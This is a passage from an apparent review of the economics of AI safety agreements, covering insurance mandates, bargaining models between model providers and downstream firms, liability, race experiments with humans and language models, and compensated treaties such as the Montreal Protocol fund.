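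### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has to judge how careful its customers are because it pays for their accidents. It can charge risky developers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or fund safety research. Insurance also encourages carelessness (moral hazard), and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. The article's author works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

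The article recommends legally requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, a mutual, that covers them all. Each would then have a stake in the others' safety, as under Friedman's scheme, but would contribute before any accident. The article would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the risk would stay with the developer.

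Critics of regulation by insurance point to industries in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. The article proposes a single insurer partly because it would have no competitors to undercut. That insurer might still misprice the risk, since AI has no long record of catastrophes from which to estimate it. The developers that owned it might also set terms that new competitors could not meet.

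Another objection is that compulsory insurance might displace direct safety regulation. An insurer has a reason to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policies. If that limit is $50 billion, a precaution that reduced the damage from a disaster from $500 billion to $100 billion would save the insurer nothing, so a regulator would still have to require it.

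## Bargaining between model providers and the firms that build on them

A provider, which trains a general AI model, already has a contract and a price with each downstream firm, which adapts the model or builds a product on it. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, have adapted OpenAI models with their own legal data to make assistants for lawyers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes the usual charges as one fee for adapting the model, based on the amount of training data, and another for using it, based on the amount of text that goes in and out. If a provider makes its model safer, its customers can compensate it through higher fees or a larger share of their revenue. Rival developers that want to pay each other for safety need a special contract, which competition authorities may object to.

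Threats also matter less between a provider and a downstream firm, because they have no joint product to sell if they fail to agree. Developer A, by contrast, could demand a higher price by making a race more attractive to itself.

### Two companies that take turns

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one downstream firm. The two first agree on how to split their revenue. The provider then raises the AI model's safety from zero to some level, and the firm decides how much to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue is proportional to its final safety. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

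If all the constants are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

provider: 0.5 × final safety − (provider's contribution)²

firm: 0.5 × final safety − (firm's contribution)².

A company that adds a little more safety pays the whole cost but gets only half of the extra revenue, so each company stops at a contribution of 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company gets 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

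A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the provider's model, for the firm's finished product, or for both. With an equal split, the formulas give these results:

| Floor | Provider adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on the firm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 on the provider | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
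| 1 on the firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the provider, 1 on the firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A floor of 0.4 on the firm lowers the product's safety to 0.4, from the 0.5 it reaches without the floor. With the floor in place, the provider knows that the firm will do the work if the provider does none. By contributing nothing, the provider loses 0.05 in revenue because safety falls, but saves its entire cost of 0.0625. The firm has to supply all the safety itself and is left with 0.04. It complies because that is still better than withdrawing the product.

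Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They proved that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, there is a safety floor just below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. The range is wider when the provider's share is larger.

These figures assume a fixed split, but in the full model the companies negotiate it after the regulator announces the floor, which can prevent some of the damage. With a floor of 0.4, the Nash bargaining solution would cut the provider's share to about 40%. At that share the provider has no reason to stop contributing, and safety stays at 0.5. A floor of 0.49, the example Laufer and colleagues use, is harder to bargain around because the provider would keep contributing only if its share were 4% or less. They found that this floor backfires under all four bargaining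 rules they considered. Under the Nash solution, each company would get about 0.125, a third less than with no rule.

Making the user of an AI tool liable for its errors can lead the designer to improve it, but if the liability is too low, it may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Under a 2024 federal rule in the United States, healthcare providers that receive federal money may not discriminate through the algorithms they use. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a physician who is liable when an AI tool's errors fall mainly on a disadvantaged group of patients. At moderate levels of liability, the physician consults the tool less often for those patients, so they lose the benefit of it. Higher liability gives the company that designs the tool a reason to make it more accurate for them, and the physician then consults it more often for them again.

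### Floors that both companies would accept

Under the last rule in the table, each company gains 0.0625 compared with no regulation, so together they would pay up to 0.125 for the rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

The companies cannot get the same result by promising each other to contribute 0.5. The payoffs from keeping or breaking that promise are as follows, with the provider's listed first.

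| | Firm adds 0.25 | Firm adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider adds 0.25** | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0.3125, 0.125 |
| **Provider adds 0.5** | 0.125, 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains 0.0625 by contributing less. The firm moves last, so it can wait until the provider has spent its money and then add only 0.25. The provider foresees this and contributes less too.

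A safety floor on only the provider or only the firm does not solve the problem. If it applies only to the provider, the firm benefits from the safer model and adds no more than before. A floor of 1 on the firm alone produces a very safe product, but the provider then contributes just enough to stop the firm from withdrawing and keeps the whole gain. The firm would oppose such a rule unless it could negotiate a larger share of the revenue.

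Laufer and colleagues proved more generally that if both companies share the revenue, safety floors slightly above what each would do anyway leave both better off. They also solved 49,686 cases of a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. The floors that helped both companies divided the burden roughly equally between them. When they varied how costly it was to combine the two goals, a floor on the firm alone led the provider to work only on performance and leave safety to the firm.

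A private contract could replace the regulator if an inspector could measure safety. The firm gains 0.0625 by breaking its promise, so a slightly larger deposit would make it comply. The provider would not need to post a deposit if the contract released the firm whenever the provider added less than 0.5. The provider would then get at most 0.1875 by cheating, compared with 0.25 by cooperating.

Such a contract must also prevent the firm from reopening the split later. Suppose the provider has already contributed 0.5 and the firm threatens to walk away. Completing the product would bring in revenue of 1 and cost the firm 0.25, leaving 0.75 to divide. If they divided it equally, the provider would receive 0.375, or 0.125 after its own costs, less than it would have earned with no agreement on safety. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Laufer and colleagues rule it out by having the companies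 settle the split before either invests.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper by the same three researchers, shows that downstream firms can respond differently to the same AI model. Some improve it further, some sell it as it is, and others don't adopt it. A safety agreement with one firm may therefore be of little use for another.

### One provider and many competing firms

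Tsoy studies a provider that invests in safety first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Its customers are several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same model to answer travellers' questions. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency, not the provider, is fined or loses reputation. The provider benefits from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

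After agreeing on a fee, each firm can do its own safety training. Its cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The constant *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and *b* determines how much more an undertrained model costs. The exponent *β* describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates, while *ρ*, which is between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that a provider's general data suits a firm's particular task less well than the firm's own. The formula follows the scaling laws that researchers have found for language models, in which errors fall quickly with the first additional data and more slowly after that.

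Each firm has a target for total safety training, at which one more unit of data costs as much as it saves. It supplies whatever part of that total the provider hasn't already done. The provider negotiates the fee separately with each firm. They divide the gain from their deal according to the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted for their bargaining power, and take the other firms' deals as given.

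Suppose ten firms each have a target of 8 units. Each unit of data costs 1, *ρ* is 0.5, and the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power unless stated otherwise. Tsoy's formulas then imply the following amounts of safety spending, all of which make the products equally safe.

| | Provider spends | Each firm spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each token of text | 3.1 | 6.0 | 62.8 |
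| Fixed subscription | 5.3 | 5.5 | 60.3 |
| Subscription, provider has 80% of the bargaining power | 15 | 4 | 55 |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 24 | 3 | 54 |

### Why the provider is underpaid

With a subscription and equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of what its safety work saves the firms. Raising its safety spending from 5.25 to 24 would cost it 18.75 and save the ten firms 25. Its fees would rise by 12.5, so it would lose 6.25. The firms would keep the other 12.5, so they could cover the provider's loss and still gain 6.25.

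No single firm would make that payment to gain only 1.25, and each would prefer to free ride on the others. An assurance contract would suit this situation. If each firm pledged 0.9 on condition that all ten did the same, the provider would be 2.75 better off and each firm 0.35 better off. Tsoy suggests a government could instead subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the firms. In this example, a subsidy of half the provider's costs would lead it to choose the cheapest arrangement.

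In the table, underpayment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because each firm makes up the shortfall by repeating work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Underpayment is more dangerous when the firms do no safety training of their own, since the safety of every product then depends on the provider alone. Even then, the provider may invest as much as would be best for industry profit, or more. A firm negotiating its fee considers how much business it would lose if its rivals had the model and it did not, which can make it willing to pay for more safety than would benefit the industry as a whole.

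A provider with more bargaining power gets a larger share of the savings, so it has a stronger reason to create them, as the third row of the table shows. This is an argument against pushing access fees as low as possible, although a provider with that power could also keep most of the profit.

A provider has a stronger reason to invest in safety if it charges firms a subscription rather than a fee for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. A per-token fee adds to the cost of every sale, so a firm that pays it sells less and loses some business to its rivals. If the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each dollar the provider collects this way costs a firm about $1.23. A subscription costs the firm exactly what it pays and does not affect how much it sells, so the provider can charge more. In Qian and colleagues' account, however,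 usage fees are the normal arrangement.

Tsoy finds that competition from other providers would lower the fees but leave safety spending much the same, as long as switching is difficult. If firms could switch with no difficulty, the providers would compete until none made any profit. If a firm used a freely available model instead, any safety training beyond what the model already had would have to come from the firm itself.

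### Competition between downstream firms

Safer products have fewer costly accidents, so a firm that invests in safety can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. With ten firms and moderately similar products, each firm values a reduction in its costs four times as highly as the industry does. If *β* is 1, each firm aims for twice as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

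That may still be too little for the public. Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with the level that maximises market welfare, meaning the firms' profits plus what customers gain from buying the products. The firms in this example exceed that level by only about 3%, and market welfare leaves out any injuries the firms do not pay for.

More competitors also reduce each firm's profits and therefore what it can gain from safety. If the number of firms rose from two to ten, each would lower its target by about a third. This makes Tsoy's result easier to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which says that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety where fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. Those conditions also describe providers better than they describe the firms that build on their models.

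### Why weak rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model

A floor on downstream firms never reduces safety spending in Tsoy's model. In the example, each firm already aims for 8 units and will supply whatever the provider does not, so a floor of 6 gives the provider no new assurance and changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 however safe the provider's model is, but a floor forces the firm to make up for the provider's neglect. A floor can therefore backfire only if the firm could make up for that neglect but would not do so without a rule.

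Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and detailed fee negotiations. But Laufer and colleagues did find backfiring under several bargaining rules, so how firms respond to a less safe AI model probably matters more. In both models, a regulator that does not know how firms would respond can avoid the problem by setting the floor above current practice. Applying the floor to the provider as well would spare the firms from doing all the extra work.

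Stricter floors have drawbacks in both models. In Tsoy's model, a floor of 10 would make each firm buy two more units of data, and a much higher one could make the firms stop using the provider's AI or drive the provider out of the market. A floor on the provider alone would at first shift work from the firms to the provider. Requiring the provider to use 25 units of data, the cheapest arrangement in the table, would save the companies 6.25 in total without making the products any safer. The products' safety would rise only if the requirement exceeded 64 units, the amount at which the provider's data alone would meet the firms' target.

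### When the victims are not customers

Both models assume that someone in the supply chain loses money when a product is unsafe. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay less for it, and in Tsoy's, accidents are expensive for the firm that sells it. Bargaining can pass these losses back to the provider. But if the victims are outsiders who don't buy the product and cannot make anyone compensate them, there is no such loss to pass back.

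Suppose that most of the harm in Laufer and colleagues' example falls on outsiders, so that customers pay only a fifth as much for each unit of safety. Without regulation, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The floors that are best for the two companies jointly would raise it to only 0.2. If final safety had to exceed 0.3, the companies would be worse off than without regulation. The earlier floors of 0.5 and 1 would cost each of them 0.15, so they would withdraw the product. The public might prefer that they withdraw it, but the companies would have no reason to agree to those floors.

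Harm to outsiders is common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not been using the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which covers AI more broadly, found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about their ordinary lives and 35% harmed users, with some incidents counted in both groups. Incident databases depend on what people notice and report, so the exact shares are uncertain.

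Company filings offer some evidence of which harms become a cost to the companies responsible. Companies registered with the American securities regulator must warn investors of important financial risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these warnings with 1,901 AI incidents. The companies involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, in 67% of cases of system failure, such as errors and security breaches, but in 2% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Alphabet, for instance, had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

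The study measures disclosure, so it cannot prove that the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing. It also leaves out developers that did not file such reports, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed groups of people, compared with 3% since then. Allmendinger and colleagues could not determine whether new laws or the arrival of ChatGPT caused the change. They argue that fines and similar penalties could turn harms to the public into financial risks for companies.

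Private contracts are a poor substitute for such penalties. A contract can settle whether the provider or its customer bears a loss, but it does not allocate anything to the person harmed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Liability law can allocate something to that person, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms may be hard to trace to a particular design choice when several companies have worked on a system.

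Tsoy's analysis suggests that the companies' total liability matters more than how it is divided between them. If a regulator moves part of the downstream firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and neither profits nor safety change. This assumes that the provider and each firm negotiate the firm's safety training along with the fee. New liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the added cost may shrink the business so much that the companies spend less on safety.

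Recent legal changes and proposals concern both questions. The European Union applies strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). It also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation. In the United States, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's support for liability to cause conflicts over who pays. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. By Tsoy's reasoning, giving more victims the right to sue should affect safety more than deciding which company in the supply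 chain pays them.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited accidents, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A firm can learn from frequent accidents how much safety training is worth and pay its provider accordingly. It has no record of catastrophes to learn from, and one could leave both companies unable to pay the damages they owe.

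## Experiments on races, payments and promises

No company has lived through an AI catastrophe, so researchers have no past cases to show how developers would behave when facing one. They can instead run experiments that give people a simplified choice between speed and safety. The players risk a few pounds and have no shareholders, so the results are better evidence of how people react to one another than of how often a real developer would neglect safety.

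### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 340 people completed an online game about two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after round five and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

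The winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk *p* of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

Two players who are always Safe can each expect half the prize, or 50 points, plus nine points from the rounds, for a total of 59. For two players who are always Unsafe, the total is 50 plus 18, or 68, but they keep those points only with probability 1 − *p*, so each can expect 68(1 − *p*). Joint safety therefore gives each player a higher expected score once *p* exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

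| Player and rival | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If these were the only two strategies, a player at 60% or 90% would do best by copying the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle region, where both racing and pacing can last. But real players can mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move adds little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, even when *p* is 90%.

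From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Most choices at 90% were Unsafe even though a pair that always chose Unsafe could expect less than an eighth of what a pair that always chose Safe would get. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The 10% group was added later. The researchers had also expected people who liked gambling to choose Unsafe more often, but which of six gambles a person picked before the race did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

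The rival's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Position in the race was a less clear predictor. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also does not hold after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

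The way players responded to rivals fits the models in which developers hold back because they expect retaliation. It also suggests how a race could start by mistake, if one developer wrongly concluded that another had stopped being careful. An Unsafe player endangers nobody else, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would give up speed to protect a rival or the public, which is the main subject of a safety agreement.

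Players also cooperate much more when they can react quickly. *A Continuous Dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, earning money continuously. In most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%, although the players didn't pay each other to cooperate. When the minute was divided into eight periods, people cooperated less than half as much, and in single-shot games they hardly cooperated at all. These results support Fudenberg and Koh's case for revealing internal progress to rivals. However, a developer's decisions take months, and stopping a training run is much harder than clicking a mouse to change a move.

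### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player race and compared them with the human players. They collected 60 sets of choices from each of seven models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
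| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it played differently from people. The human players' choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done, while the rival's last move did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's next one. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk far more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 appeared in two.

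The same researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, each race using copies of a single model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Several formal models predict that more competitors make a race more reckless. These results neither support nor contradict that prediction, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

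Instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the game itself. In the five models tested this way, out of seven, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well such models follow the race. Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A company that used a model for advice on a slowdown would have reason to check the model's arithmetic and ask the question in several wordings.

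### Offering language models a payment

Neither race experiment let the players pay each other. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the offer of a payment in *GT-HarmBench*, but only on language models and only in games with a single move. They wrote short stories about high-stakes decisions and asked models what one of the two parties should do. In one story, two companies each decide whether to rush out a system that will run power grids or delay it to finish safety work. Each model advised both parties, so its score depended on how well its two pieces of advice fitted together.

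The stories follow six standard games. Without any intervention, the 15 models reached the outcome that is best for the worse-off party at these average rates:

| Game | What makes it difficult | Best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by not cooperating | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays only if the other side does too | 57% |
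| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way | 77% |
| Coordination | Any match will do, but the sides can't talk | 80% |
| No Conflict | Nothing | 100% |

The averages hide large differences between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended cooperation to both sides in 98% of cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

Cobben and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each story, describing one of five interventions. In three of them, the other side sent a message that it intended to cooperate, bound itself by contract to do so, or offered a substantial payment that made cooperation "more profitable for you than any alternative". In the other two, both sides signed an agreement with penalties, or a respected mediator recommended cooperating. In the first version of the study, all five raised the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff, by 13 to 18 percentage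 points from a baseline of 59%. In a revised version with fewer stories, the gains ranged from 3 points for the contract to 31 for the mediator. In both versions, the gain from payments fell between those from the contract and the mediator.

In theory, the effect of a payment depends on the game. A large enough payment removes the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and the risk of cooperating alone in a Stag Hunt. In a Coordination game, neither side gains by choosing differently from the other, so the offer can only help both sides settle on the same option. The contract's weak result also makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player still does better by defecting when the other side is bound to cooperate.

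The mediator's success is harder to explain in theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation leaves every payoff unchanged, while the payment was supposed to make cooperation the most profitable choice. Models that were weighing payoffs should therefore have responded more to the payment. They may well have treated the recommendation as a hint about the right answer. If so, the benchmark measures how models respond to wording more than whether compensation works. Another test also suggests that wording matters. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed 14 of the models only a table of payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50% to 3%, and 12 of the models stopped cooperating altogether.

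The payment in these stories was also fixed in advance, so nobody had to decide how much to offer or whether the other side's restraint was worth the price. Those decisions are the hard parts of a real bargain.

### People bargaining over a right

Economists have run experiments on these harder parts since the early 1980s. In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the best-known test of Coase's argument that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Two people sat together with a list of outcomes, each of which paid them set sums of money. A coin toss made one of them the controller, who could choose any outcome without the other's consent. The controller could take about $11 or $12 and leave the other person with nothing. Another outcome paid the pair $14 in total, which they could sign a contract to split however they liked.

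As Coase predicted, nearly all the pairs chose the efficient outcome, worth $14 in total, but the way they divided the money was surprising. A controller who can get $12 alone should accept no less than $12, and the Nash bargaining solution would give that controller $13. Many controllers instead agreed to an equal split of $7 each, $5 less than they could have taken alone.

In a later study, *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer had some pairs play a game of skill to decide who would be the controller, and told the winners that they had earned the right. These controllers were much more likely to insist on at least what they could have had alone. People seem to share equally when one of them gets the advantage by luck, and to feel entitled to more when they have worked for it.

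An AI developer with a lead will almost certainly believe it earned that lead. For developers A and B, joint restraint is worth 13 in total, so an equal split would give each 6.5. A gets 6 from racing, so it could accept this, and B would gain a great deal. But if A could get 8 from racing, an equal split would leave it worse off than no deal, and its managers would find that hard to justify to shareholders. A rival that held out for equal shares because they seemed fair could then prevent an agreement that would benefit both companies.

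Hoffman and Spitzer's players also bargained under unusually good conditions. They talked face to face, knew each other's payoffs and could rely on the experimenter to enforce the contract. The controller's choice affected both players, but the other player, unlike a rival developer, had no dangerous move of their own.

### Paying a rival to cooperate

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a procedure for cases like this, known as the compensation mechanism. Each player first makes a binding promise to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both then see the promises and choose whether to cooperate.

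The mechanism would suit A and B. Suppose B promises A 4.1 for being Safe, and A promises B 1.1 for being Safe. With A's payoff listed first, the game becomes:

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 8, 5 | 6.1, 4.9 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 7.9, 2.1 | 6, 3 |

A now does better by choosing Safe whatever B does, and if A chooses Safe, B does better with Safe too. If both choose Safe, B pays A a net 3, which is the Nash price from the earlier example. When B simply paid A 3, the agreement also needed deposits. With two promises, a developer that races forfeits the other's payment.

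James Andreoni and Varian tested the mechanism in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). People first played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and then a version in which they could make these promises. Cooperation roughly doubled, from about a quarter of choices to about half, but theory predicts that everyone should cooperate. Andreoni and Varian found signs that people's feelings about fairness interfered with the incentives.

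*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Frechette and Qin, 2005) examined which promises work, using games in which the two players had different payoffs, as A and B do. People again cooperated much more often when they could promise payments. They were most likely to succeed when the two promises were equal, and they did better when the payments narrowed the gap between their final earnings than when the payments widened it.

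Fairness mattered partly because the promises did not guarantee cooperation in these games. Whenever the promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, mutual defection remained one too. Each player therefore had to trust the other to cooperate, and a lopsided offer may have made that harder. For A and B, joint restraint gives A 5 and B 8 without payments, and A 8 and B 5 with the promises above, so the gap stays at 3 but now favors A. A net payment of 1.5 from B to A would leave them equal at 6.5 and might be easier to agree on, even though A could argue for more.

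These experiments also let players promise money only for the other person's cooperation, which ruled out the self-binding promises that undo cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model. The results therefore support a limited menu of standard promises, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if developers could write any contract they wanted.

### Larger groups with unequal gains

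Most of this evidence comes from pairs. Hoffman and Spitzer later repeated their test with larger groups and still found mostly efficient bargains, so adding more parties does not by itself prevent efficient bargaining. But their participants could not opt out of the negotiation, unlike those in the earlier experiment on Coasian bargaining.

Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels studied how such groups should negotiate in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021). Group members negotiated how much each would contribute to a public good. They differed in what contributing cost them and in what they gained from the good, and nobody had to join. Some groups negotiated a separate commitment for each member, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. Others negotiated a common commitment that was the same for everybody, or a more complicated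 one adjusted to each member's situation.

The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation, both when the experimenters enforced the agreements and when compliance was voluntary. Enforcement also increased cooperation most under the uniform commitment. A member who proposes a higher uniform commitment is asking everyone to contribute more, whereas a member who offers more under separate commitments raises only their own contribution.

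These experiments weaken the case for tailoring compensation to each developer's losses. Tailoring gave people more to argue about, and the simple rule did better even though it suited some members less well. Developers might get further by agreeing on one safety requirement for everyone, such as a fixed share of computing power for safety work, and adding payments only for a company that would otherwise refuse. However, the groups in the experiments had no outside rivals, whereas an AI developer that accepts a common requirement may lose business to one that does not.

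### Compensation in an AI race

No published experiment appears to have let people pay one another for safety in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to their game, but have not yet done so. The closest test is GT-HarmBench, which used language models as players and represented the payment with a line of text.

A small change to the race game would test prize sharing. Each player would receive half of the 100 points whoever won, and the winner would still risk losing everything. Always choosing Safe would then score higher on average than always choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did, once the maximum risk exceeded about 19%. Under the original rules, a player facing a rival who is always Unsafe does better with Safe only when the maximum risk exceeds 92%. Shared prizes should therefore lead to far more Safe choices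 in the groups with a maximum risk of 60% or 90%. If people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, the formal models of Tan and Gan would overestimate the effect of prize sharing.

Both players in this game start level, so testing compensation for a leader would require another change. The experimenters could give one player a head start of several steps and let the other offer points in exchange for Safe choices. They could then see whether the follower offers enough, whether the leader treats the head start as earned, and whether either player keeps the deal when the race is close.

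## Compensated agreements in other fields, and proposals to copy them

Governments have compensated one another for restraint for more than half a century, with far more at stake than in a deal a laboratory could offer. Four of these agreements, on ozone, nuclear weapons, oil and a refrigerant by-product, had very different results.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, but poorer countries' use of the chemicals was growing fast, and China and India would not join without help. In 1990 the rich members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992.

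Developing countries qualified for the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund if they used less than 0.3 kg of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year, according to the NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*. The fund covers the extra cost of switching to a substitute, for example by re-equipping a refrigerator factory, rather than the far larger value of the switch to the rest of the world. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion and the fund had paid out $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The recipients had phased out 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone, which works out to about $7,600 paid out per tonne.

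The largest payments came in instalments. In 1999, for example, the fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC production, with each year's money depending on checks that output had fallen as planned. The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

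The world has now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. But there has been cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They detected the breach from air samples, without entering any factories. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

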